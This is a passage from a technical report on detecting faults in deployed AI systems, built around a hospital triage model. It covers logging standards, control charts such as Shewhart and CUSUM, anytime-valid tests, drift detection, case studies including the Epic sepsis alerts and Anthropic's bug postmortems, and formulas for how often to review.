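The core of this argument is close to true by definition, since nobody can recover from a record what it does not contain. How much it matters in practice depends on how many real logs lack the necessary details, and Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if most already had them. The report proposes an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a bare log, one a log with relations, and one a log with relations and labels. The experiment has no results yet. The argument also excludes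 statistical properties such as fairness, so it does not cover the pattern in women's scores.

Janssen predicts that recording more events without the missing labels and relations will improve oversight less and less. That prediction is a good test to apply before buying more storage. At the hospital, a million more lines reading "completed, no errors" would not show whether any patient had an oxygen reading.

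### The unfinished logging standard

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to help providers decide what to log, but it does not appear to be final. Voting on the 2025 draft ran until February 2026. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the text had reached the final-draft stage. An undated ISO/IEC directory entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, also lists it as a final draft. DIN, the German standards body, seems to expect a 2026 edition, judging by the title on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

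A European companion standard matters more for compliance. Smith explains that the European standards build on the international work and link it to the AI Act. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. The companion standard on logging went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue page, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. That would leave providers of systems like the hospital's about six months before the high-risk rules apply.

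The AI Act sets no interval for monitoring. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 would partly fill this gap for deployers by requiring the provider's technical documentation to recommend "a frequency and scope of monitoring for relevant events", though the recommendation could still be poor.

Its effect on log contents is less certain. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association VDE, the information that logs must capture is mostly about errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. Logging only errors would miss the hospital's fault, because the model accepted the blank and returned a score without producing an error. The draft also lists unusual inputs and model drift among the events that should trigger logging, so a provider would catch the fault if it counted a missing vital sign as an unusual input.

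### Warnings that nobody read

A more complete log does not help if nobody reads it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described an example in its 2013 order against Knight Capital, a trading firm. On 1 August 2012, Knight was running new trading software but had failed to install it on one of its servers. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, the faulty server sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

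The software was not AI, but the hospital risks the same failure. The fault generated emails nearly an hour and a half before it did any damage, and nobody was assigned to read them. The emails look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. "Power Peg disabled" does not sound like a warning of disaster, and someone who read it might have ignored it. But if staff had been instructed to investigate any such message before trading began, they would have had time to find the server.

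An organisation can have evidence of a break-in in its logs and still learn of it from someone else. Verizon's 2010 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 86% of victims had evidence of the breach in their logs, yet outsiders discovered 61% of the breaches. A more recent figure from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, is only slightly better. Its *M-Trends 2025* report found that 57% of the organisations in its 2024 investigations first learned of the intrusion from someone outside. The comparison is rough because the two companies investigated different sets of victims. Mandiant's figure also doesn't show how many victims had evidence in their logs, and an outsider may discover a breach first even when the victim reads its logs diligently.

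### How many hospitals say they monitor

The reported share of hospitals that monitor their AI depends heavily on how many models a hospital must monitor to be counted. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey and is the source of the 58.1% quoted at the start of this account. That is a percentage of hospitals that use such AI, not of all hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, analysed the same survey and reported 79%. The higher figure includes both the 58% or so of hospitals that monitored or evaluated all or most of their models after installation and another 20% or so that did it for some or a few.

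Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% who said they did no monitoring at all. The "don't know" answers are notable because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. However, IT staff were accountable for evaluating predictive AI at only 41% of the hospitals, so some of these respondents were answering for another department.

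The survey also defined monitoring loosely. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, a study that used the same questions, explains that respondents estimated what proportion of their predictive AI had been through each of three kinds of local evaluation, including monitoring after implementation. The published results give the proportion of models covered, but not how often anyone checked them or what happened when they found a problem. A hospital that checked each model once a year could reasonably have answered "all".

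Both percentages are therefore best treated as upper limits on monitoring as defined here, which includes regular examination and a duty to act. About half of the hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for the types of hospital that did not. The figures are also two years old. The American Hospital Association (2026) included AI in its survey again this year. Asking hospitals when they last did a review would be more informative than asking again whether they monitor.

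### Why nobody reads the logs

The most basic reason stored logs go unread is that nobody is specifically assigned to read them. In the brief by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues liken this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. That arrangement works when each group has its own task, but when four groups share one task, each can assume that another has done it. Participants in the NIST workshops were still asking who should monitor and "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

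Deployers may also assume that the provider is monitoring the system. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, heard "that is the vendor's job" while assessing about a dozen organisations' readiness for the AI Act. Most mid-sized companies had policies on keeping logs, but often could not show that the policies covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. When Sharma asks for the escalation path or the threshold for suspending a system, "the room often goes quiet". This is one consultant's impression of a small number of organisations, and a consultant has an interest in finding gaps, but it fits what practitioners told NIST.

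Reviewers may also lack a baseline or a planned response. One workshop participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Another found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Reviewers with neither gain little from reading the logs because they have no way to settle the questions that come up, so it is not surprising that they stop reading them.

Cost is an obstacle to reviewing logs, though the amount depends on the method. If a member of staff spent two minutes on each of the hospital's 400 daily entries, the work would take more than 13 hours a day. An emergency department is unlikely to pay for that, and a tired reader would miss things. A program can count the missing readings in seconds, but the hospital would still have to pay to set up the checks and employ people who can investigate the results. NIST's participants mentioned the general expense and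 the difficulty of hiring qualified experts and training existing staff. Some thought that organisations would avoid monitoring until it became cheaper.

Audits that check only whether logs are kept can make it even less likely that anyone reads them, because managers then have a certificate and less reason to spend money on review. One of NIST's participants doubted whether anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring at all, given how often compliance fails.

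A better audit would start from a single case, such as a patient from last October. The auditor could ask for the inputs, the model version, the score, the nurse's decision and the outcome, and time how long the hospital takes to produce them. The auditor could also ask which of that month's figures someone reviewed, what the reviewer expected and what they did about any difference. The hospital could answer these questions only if someone had been using the log, whereas it could pass the usual retention check just by storing it.

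## How anomalies are detected: baselines, thresholds and statistical tests

If an auditor asks what a reviewer expected of October's figures, the answer should come from choices the hospital made before October. Someone has to pick a quantity to monitor, measure its normal value, decide how far it may move before an alert goes out, and write down what the recipient should check first. Most of the statistical methods for this are older than AI. E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, one of the main methods, in 1954, and manufacturers use it for quality control. Practice for AI systems is less settled. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods as "nascent" and list detecting drift among the field's difficulties.

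### Choosing a quantity

The hospital could follow six kinds of signal.

| Signal | Example in the hospital | How soon it can reveal a fault | Harmless reason for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients scored without an oxygen reading | Minutes | Staff enter readings later than usual |
| Outputs | Share of "urgent" scores (levels 1 and 2) | Days | A wave of influenza |
| Human overrides | Share of scores that nurses change | Hours | New triage guidance |
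| Outcomes | Share of patients scored 4 or 5 who later need intensive care | Days to weeks | New rules on who gets an intensive-care bed |
| Complaints | Staff reports of odd scores per week | Days | A meeting that reminded staff to report |
| Differences between groups | Gap in urgent scores between women and men with chest pain | Weeks | A real difference in how ill the two groups are |

Signals close to the cause of a fault change quickly but detect few kinds of fault. The share of missing oxygen readings would reveal the broken data link within minutes, but it would stay at 3% if an update made the model misjudge perfectly good readings. Transfers to intensive care would reveal both faults, but only after days of harm. The hospital therefore needs both kinds of signal.

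A simple rule is enough to detect a sudden, total failure. An alert after three patients in a row without an oxygen reading would catch the broken link at the third patient, which takes about 11 minutes at the average arrival rate and longer at 2 a.m. If 3% of patients normally lack a reading and the blanks occur independently, three in a row happen by chance only about once every three months.

Complaint counts also need a baseline. If nurses normally file two reports a week about odd scores, chance alone would produce seven or more in about one week out of 220. Seven reports in a week would therefore deserve an investigation, even if each one looked minor.

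### Measuring the baseline

A supplier's performance figures are a poor baseline. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a local check of the Epic Sepsis Model, for which Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The hospital's researchers measured 0.63, using a definition of sepsis closer to official ones and leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. If the hospital had used Epic's figures as its baseline, it would have been comparing its results with a level the model had never reached there.

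When a baseline is measured locally, any fault already present becomes part of "normal". Suppose that in one month 300 women and 300 men arrive with chest pain, and 40% of the women and 52% of the men get urgent scores. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is about 4 percentage points, so a 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the system has scored women lower since installation, a chart designed to detect changes will not show the problem.

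*P Chart*, a guide to statistical software, distinguishes between limits calculated from initial data and limits calculated from a standard fixed beforehand. The hospital needs a fixed standard for differences between groups. It could, for example, require the gap between women and men in urgent scores to match the gap in how many of each turn out to need urgent care.

A baseline that keeps updating can also hide slow drift. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), drift detectors most often compare new data with the average of all observations so far, including the newest. If the urgent share were 25% for 30 days and then 20% for another 30, that average would fall to 22.5%, and the drop would appear to be 2.5 percentage points instead of 5. It is safer to freeze the baseline and change it only when someone has explained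 why the normal level has changed.

### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart, an American physicist, devised the simplest control chart in the 1920s. It plots one figure per period against the baseline, with a limit on each side. For a share *p* among *n* patients, the usual limits are

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root gives the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. At the hospital, *p* is 25% and *n* is 400, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points and the limits are 18.5% and 31.5%. A day therefore triggers an alert if fewer than about 74 patients or more than about 126 receive urgent scores.

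Statisticians compare control charts by their average run length, the average number of checks until an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. If the figures follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall more than three standard deviations from the mean by chance, so a three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about once every 370 checks, or about once a year with daily checks.

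If a fault moved 20 patients a day out of the urgent levels, as the 5% error rate in the earlier example could, a typical day would have 80 urgent scores, which is still inside the limits. The count would fall outside the limits on roughly one day in four, so the chart would reveal the fault after about 80 wrong scores on average.

The formula also assumes that patients arrive independently and that the true share never varies. Differences between weekdays and outbreaks of influenza violate both assumptions. If the real standard deviation between days were 3 points instead of 2.2, limits of 18.5% and 31.5% would produce a false alarm about every 33 days instead of every 370. The hospital can correct for this by calculating the variation from its own daily figures, with separate limits for different weekdays if necessary.

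Crossing a threshold shows only that the day was unusual compared with this baseline. The hospital can decide in advance how to narrow down the cause. If urgent scores become less common while nurses raise the urgency of more patients than usual, the problem is more likely to be the scores than a change in the patients. If urgent scores become more common, overrides stay normal and influenza patients are filling the wards, the mix of patients has probably changed. The person on duty should also check for missing inputs and for a recent update by the provider.

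### CUSUM for small, lasting changes

A Shewhart chart judges each day separately, so it wastes the evidence in a run of slightly low days. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds that evidence up. To watch for a fall, the hospital converts each day's count into *z*, its distance from the baseline in standard deviations (here 8.66 patients), and updates a running total:

*C*(today) = max(0, *C*(yesterday) − *z* − *k*).

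The allowance *k* makes the total *C* shrink on ordinary days, though never below zero. The system sends an alert when *C* passes a threshold *h*. A second total, with the sign of *z* reversed, is used to detect a rise. *k* is usually half the shift that the hospital most wants to catch, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. In this invented run, *h* is 5 and a fault begins on day 4.

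| Day | Urgent scores | *z* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 96 | −0.46 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 101 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 88 | −1.39 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 91 | −1.04 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 84 | −1.85 | 2.77 |
| 7 | 93 | −0.81 | 3.08 |
| 8 | 86 | −1.62 | 4.20 |
| 9 | 90 | −1.15 | 4.85 |
| 10 | 85 | −1.73 | 6.08 |

Every count is well inside the Shewhart limits, but CUSUM gives an alarm on day 10. In *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, Bourazas (2026) estimates the start of a change as the first observation after the CUSUM total was last zero. That is day 4 here, so staff know roughly which patients to reassess.

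The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for both charts, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 for CUSUM. The second column below gives each shift as a number of patients at the hospital.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Patients a day | Shewhart: checks until alarm | CUSUM: checks until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 155 | 38 |
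| 1 | 9 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 17 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 26 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the comparison is about 380 wrong scores against 90. A Shewhart chart detects big jumps slightly faster, so people often run both. Running both causes more false alarms, at worst about one every 206 days.

Raising *h* makes false alarms much less frequent and delays detection only a little. In Bourazas's table of thresholds for a one-sided chart with *k* = 0.5, raising *h* from 3.5 to 5.07 lengthens the gap between false alarms from 200 checks to 1,000. By an approximation in the same lectures, the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from about 7 checks to 10 or 11.

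These figures assume that each day's deviation is independent of the previous day's. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, a chart designed for one false alarm in 200 checks gives one in 38. An influenza wave causes this kind of carryover, because a busy Tuesday usually follows a busy Monday. Bourazas recommends predicting each day from the previous ones and running CUSUM on the prediction errors.

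Risk adjustment is another way to handle a changing mix of patients. The hospital would calculate the expected number of urgent scores from the ages and complaints of that day's patients, instead of expecting 100 every day. It should leave oxygen readings out of that calculation, because the missing readings that lower the scores could also lower the expected number, and the chart would then not show the drop.

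### Why many checks produce many false alarms

At a rate of one false alarm in 370 checks, if the hospital checked 50 independent signals hourly, it would make 1,200 checks a day and get about three false alarms. To reduce that to one a week, it would have to widen the limits to about 3.85 standard deviations. It would then take about five checks on average to detect a sudden shift of three standard deviations, compared with two on a three-sigma chart.

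Hourly checks can also be useless for some signals. Only about 17 patients arrive in an average hour, so the lower three-sigma limit for the urgent share is below zero, and even an hour with no urgent scores would not trigger an alert. The review interval therefore has to suit the number of cases.

A related problem is that repeating an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if people run it once, at a time they chose beforehand. Thirty independent daily tests have a 79% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰). Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far raises the chance more slowly, to about 14% after five equally spaced looks and 19% after ten, but it keeps climbing towards certainty. A team that watches a live dashboard until something looks significant will therefore eventually get a significant result,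 even if nothing has changed.

### Tests that remain valid at every look

Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of a false alarm ever occurring, however often people check the data. One kind, the test martingale, works like a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the gambler starts with €1 and bets that the share of missing oxygen readings has risen from 3% to 10%. Each missing reading multiplies the money by 0.10/0.03, or 3.33, and each reading that arrives multiplies it by 0.90/0.97, or 0.93. If the share is still 3%, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning €1 into €100. Setting the alarm at €100 therefore limits the chance of ever getting a false alarm to 1% over the system's whole life.

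If the link broke at the start, the money would pass €100 with the fourth patient. If the share of blanks rose only to 10%, the alarm would go off after roughly 90 patients, or between five and six hours.

A later fault is harder to detect because the gambler loses steadily while the system works normally. After one normal day, the €1 has typically shrunk to less than a millionth of a euro. The hospital can avoid this by holding most of the money back and placing a fresh bet each day. If the stake for day *d* is 1/(*d*(*d* + 1)) euros, the stakes never total more than €1 and the guarantee still holds. On day 100, a complete break would then trigger the alarm after 12 patients instead of four. CUSUM solves the same problem by resetting to zero, which is like giving a ruined gambler new money. It detects faults quickly at any date, but it will eventually give a false alarm.

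These bets need a known baseline, but conformal test martingales do not, because they rank each new value among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the gambler bets that some ranks will come up more often than others. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that values from after a change join the pool, so later ones look typical and the evidence weakens, as happens with an updating baseline. Comparing new values with a fixed sample avoids this problem, but the classical proof that false alarms stay rare then no longer applies. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) offers a method with a new proof that does not assume an unlimited sample or a particular data distribution.

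A confidence sequence applies the same idea to an estimate such as an error rate. The sequence is a range that is recalculated with each new case and has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one moment fixed in advance. The hospital can therefore check a confidence sequence at any time, but the sequence is wider than an ordinary interval, so the alarm comes somewhat later.

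### When drift matters

Drift tests compare recent data with a reference period. Financial firms often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into groups and adds up (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*) across them, where *b* is a group's share in the reference period and *a* is its share now. Many treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, objects that such rules lack theoretical grounding and known error rates. The rule would be nearly useless at the hospital. If the share of urgent scores fell from 25% to 20%, the PSI for the two groups, "urgent" and "not urgent", would be 0.014, and the share would have to fall to about 9% for the PSI to pass 0.2.

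Even a sensitive drift test detects only changes in the data, which may not affect the model's accuracy. If a clinic for minor injuries opened next door, the hospital's patients would be older and sicker, but the model might score them as accurately as before. A model can also become less accurate without any change in the readings it uses. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, mentions that statins, which lower cholesterol, made models of heart-disease risk inaccurate. A patient on statins could have the same readings as an earlier patient but a lower risk, and a test that examined only the readings would have missed the difference.

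Solozobov produced both situations with 590,540 online payments by training a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and then altering the data from later months. In one version, Solozobov added random noise to three of the 52 inputs. The input monitor reached its worst possible value in the first altered month, but the model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without. The model was weak to begin with, so its score had little room to fall, but an alert at that point would have sent someone looking for damage that was not there.

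In another version, Solozobov left the inputs unchanged and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate. Every monitor necessarily gave the same readings as on the unaltered data, because none of them used the labels, but real fraudsters can create the same blind spot by making their payments look normal.

Some newer monitors are designed to separate harmless drift from harmful drift. The method in *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild shifts, raises an alarm for extreme ones and helps identify the cause. This reduces unnecessary alerts, but no method that uses only inputs can detect whether the correct answers have changed.

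### When the truth comes late or never

Until the ground truth arrives, the hospital has three ways to judge the scores, and each relies on an assumption that can fail.

**Proxy signals** are indirect signs of a fault, used when the correct answers are unavailable. They include missing inputs, shifts in scores, nurses' overrides and disagreement between two models. They reveal a fault only if it changes what they measure. Overrides are the best proxy here, because nurses can see the patient as well as the score. But nurses who have learned to trust the system may stop overriding it even when it is wrong.

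**Performance estimation** estimates a model's accuracy from its own confidence. If the model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of belonging to the level it assigned, it should be right about 80 of them. This estimate is accurate only if the model's probabilities are, and drift can make them inaccurate. Solozobov warns that the method then usually overestimates performance. Kopanitsa studied an intensive-care system whose calibration declined, so such an estimate would have become less reliable as the system got worse.

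**A small labelled sample** is the safest of these. Experts check a few cases, and a second model guesses the correct answers for the rest. Suppose the second model judges 6% of a month's scores to be wrong. In a random sample of 300 patients, it judges 5% of the scores to be wrong, but the experts find that 8% are. The second model's estimate was 3 percentage points too low in the sample, so adding 3 points to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 9% for the month. The correction works even if the second model is poor, but the sample must be random. If staff check only suspicious cases, or only patients who stayed in hospital long enough to have a known outcome, the correction will be wrong.

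*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with a confidence sequence. Its monitor raises an alarm when the average error since launch is clearly above the original error plus a tolerance. At each step, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In an image-recognition test with gradually increasing noise, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labelled cases did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test.

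The researchers also monitored a language model that faced harder questions from step 200. Its error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the combined method and 530 with labels alone. Replacing a small second model with GPT-4.1 reduced the average time to alarm from 509 steps to 450. When no harmful shift had occurred, the false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout.

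The study supports labelling a few cases, but adding unlabelled cases helps only modestly. Sixteen patients arrive at the hospital in about an hour. If the delays from the image test also applied at the hospital, the method that combines labelled and unlabelled cases would take 6.7 days to detect the fault, and labelled cases alone would take 8.3 days.

Averaging the error rate since launch is a greater weakness. Suppose the rate is 4% for 300 days and then jumps to 10%, with a tolerance of 2 points. The average would not reach the 6% limit until 150 days after the jump. An organisation using this method for long would need to restart the average regularly.

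### The sepsis model of spring 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at that hospital and 23 others. The model was producing alerts for 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. The number of daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

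A control chart might have revealed the problem sooner. In the eight weeks before the first case, the combined share for the 24 hospitals averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points, which gives an upper limit of 10.3%. The share was 10.6% in the second week of the outbreak and 15.2% in the third. The number of alerts would have been a worse signal because the hospitals had fewer patients. In the second week, it was 911 a day, slightly below the earlier average. Eight weeks is a short baseline, and one hospital's figures would have been noisier than the total for 24, but the third week's share was far above any plausible limit.

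A chart would not have explained the jump. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, call the alerts spurious and attribute them to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues, who did not measure the model's accuracy, point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, which can account for the higher share. Both effects may have been present. Either way, the hospital had a good reason to act, because nurses short of time can't follow up so many alerts, even correct ones.

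Newer clinical studies mostly test charts on artificial faults. *KAISEN* (2026) reports CUSUM results for models of 16 diseases, with a shift injected into each of 48 runs. With the threshold at four standard deviations, the charts caught 41 of the shifts and gave 59 false alarms. At eight, they caught 38 and gave 11 false alarms, while the median delay rose from zero to two time windows. Missing three more shifts to avoid 48 false alarms seems worthwhile, unless one of those three would have harmed patients. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart of the share of cancers that a model finds, and reports few false alarms and short delays under simulated changes in the patient population. Neither result shows how many faults such a chart would catch in a working hospital, where nobody knows in advance when a fault will occur.

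*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using risk-adjusted CUSUM to monitor another signal, how often clinicians disagree with an AI model that judges a clinical system's output. It also warns that switching off a model that blocks unsafe output or routes urgent cases can remove a safeguard, so hospitals should check the fallback before release. The same advice applies to the triage score, because the nurses need to be able to assess 400 patients a day if it is switched off.

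### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

AI companies with far more data than a hospital can also miss a fault for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that worsened the answers of Claude, its AI model. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to one version, Sonnet 4, began going to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two other bugs began in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

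Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routing change. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

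An overall test can miss such a fault. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly. Chance alone moves that result by about one percentage point between runs, while a bug that affects 0.8% of requests and ruins half of those answers lowers it by less than half a point. A count of short requests arriving at the long-text servers would have had a baseline near zero, so even 0.8% would have stood out. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the systems customers use, and it added a test for unexpected characters.

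In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent to three product changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to write shorter answers. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

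Again, neither the evaluations nor staff use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the faults. Other organisations can make such faults easier to find by attaching the model version, configuration and time to every complaint. The hospital could then chart complaints by version and compare any jump with its list of recent changes.

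## How often to review, and how risk and setting change the answer

The review cadence is how often a person or program checks a control chart, and which events prompt an extra check. There is no accepted standard for it. Rao and colleagues list "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" among the field's open questions, and one participant in their workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A hospital can use arithmetic to narrow the answer considerably if it is willing to roughly quantify its faults.

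### What the interval adds to the delay

Suppose the hospital checks the urgency scores every *T* days and a fault begins at a random moment. If it begins just after a check, it waits almost *T* days for the next one, and if it begins just before, it hardly waits at all. The average wait is *T*/2. Somebody then needs time to decide whether the anomaly is real, so the average detection delay is *T*/2 + *a*, where *a* is the triage time. Harm grows with the delay, the number of people affected and the severity of each case:

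harm = 400 × *p* × *s* × (*T*/2 + *a* + *R*).

As before, *p* is the share of the 400 daily patients whose score the fault changes, and *R* is the time from detection to action. The new symbol *s* is the average harm from one wrong score. The table uses the earlier rate of 20 wrong scores a day and an assumed triage time of half a day.

| Interval between checks | Average wait for a check | Wrong scores before a responsible person knows |
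|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 10 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 20 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 80 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 310 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 3,660 |

Going from monthly to weekly checks avoids 230 wrong scores per fault, while going from daily to hourly checks avoids only 10. By that point triage accounts for nearly all of the delay, so the hospital would gain more from faster triage.

Uneven gaps between checks lengthen the average wait between a fault and the next check. If staff check at nine every weekday morning, three-sevenths of faults begin between Friday's check and Monday's, and the average wait is 0.93 days, compared with 0.5 if they check every day. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which applies to companies that handle card payments, therefore recommends checking logs seven days a week, including holidays. An emergency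 department has the same reason to check its logs every day.

### Two formulas for rare hidden faults

Some faults are invisible in ordinary work, and only a check reveals them. Engineers in functional safety, the field concerned with protective equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, have a simple approximation for these. Let λ be the average number of faults a year and *T* the interval between checks, in years. Each fault stays hidden for *T*/2 on average, so the system spends about λ*T*/2 of its time in undetected failure. If the hospital tolerates a share *U*, the longest acceptable interval is

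*T* = 2*U*/λ.

With two faults a year and 1% tolerated, *T* is 0.01 years, or 3.65 days. The hospital would have a hidden fault for 3.65 days a year on average, or about 73 wrong scores at 20 a day.

This limits the average risk, but some engineers limit the risk just before the next check, when it is highest. In *Deriving Task Periodicities Within Reliability Centered Maintenance (RCM)*, Berneski considers a switch that fails once in 15,000 hours on average and must be 95% likely to work whenever someone needs it. This requires a test every 769 hours. Setting λ*T*/2 to 5% would give about 1,500 hours, so a hospital that writes "95% reliable" into a contract should specify whether that means on average or just before each test.

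The other formula weighs the cost of checking against the cost of not checking. Let *c* be the cost of one check and *h* the harm per day, in money, while a fault stays hidden. With *T* in days and λ in faults per day, the average daily cost is

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*)).

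Suppose a check costs €500 and faults occur twice a year. The best interval between checks is about 4 days if a hidden fault does €10,000 of harm a day, and about 43 days if it does €100 a day.

The numbers can be rough. Because of the square root, an estimate of harm that is four times too low only doubles the interval, which raises the total cost by 25%. Cheap checks change the best interval far more. If a program does the same check for five cents, the best interval falls from about four days to about an hour, although frequent checks also produce more false alarms.

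Many clinicians will be uncomfortable putting a monetary value on injury to patients. The first formula doesn't require one, but somebody still has to decide that 1% is tolerable, and that decision implies a monetary value. A hospital could use both formulas and treat a large difference between their results as a sign that one of its assumptions is wrong.

Both formulas assume that faults begin at random and at a steady rate, that harm builds up evenly, that faults are repaired as soon as they are found and that every check finds the fault. The last assumption is the weakest. If a check finds an existing fault with probability θ, independently each time, the average delay is *T*(1/θ − 1/2). At θ = 50%, this is three times as long as with perfect checks, so the 3.65-day interval would have to shrink to 1.2 days to keep the same average delay. If the check examines the wrong thing, θ is zero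 and checking more often does not help. Gaps in what is monitored seem to be common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, divides a working system into five layers, from incoming data to effects on users. None of the sources it reviewed covered monitoring of all five layers, and only eight covered four.

The fault rate is also hard to know. If the hospital's true rate were three faults a year, there would still be a 5% chance of a year with none. A fault-free first year therefore does not rule out that rate, which would call for checks every 2.4 days. According to a paper on Reliabilityweb, a site for maintenance engineers, organisations prevent serious failures if they can, so they never collect the data that would show how often such failures occur. They have plenty of data on trivial failures, where a precise interval hardly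 matters.

### The objection from maintenance engineering

Many maintenance engineers would say these formulas start from the wrong quantity. Their method, reliability-centred maintenance, which the airline industry developed, relies on the P-F interval, the time between the point at which an inspector could first detect that a part is failing (P) and the point at which the part no longer does its job (F). A worn bearing, for example, may vibrate for weeks before it seizes. Inspections have to be closer together than this interval, according to the trade publication Plant Services. Gary West, an engineer writing for Reliabilityweb, gives half the interval as the usual choice.

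On the strict version of this view, how often the bearing fails and how much damage its failure does determine whether inspection is worth doing, but not how often to do it. If a bearing goes from first vibration to seizure in three weeks, quarterly inspections will usually miss the warning, however expensive the machine is.

Severity alone is a poor basis for reviewing "high-risk" systems monthly and "medium-risk" ones quarterly, because it doesn't account for how quickly a fault causes harm. A quarterly review would come too late for a moderate fault that does all its damage in an afternoon, while a severe fault that develops over two years doesn't need daily checks.

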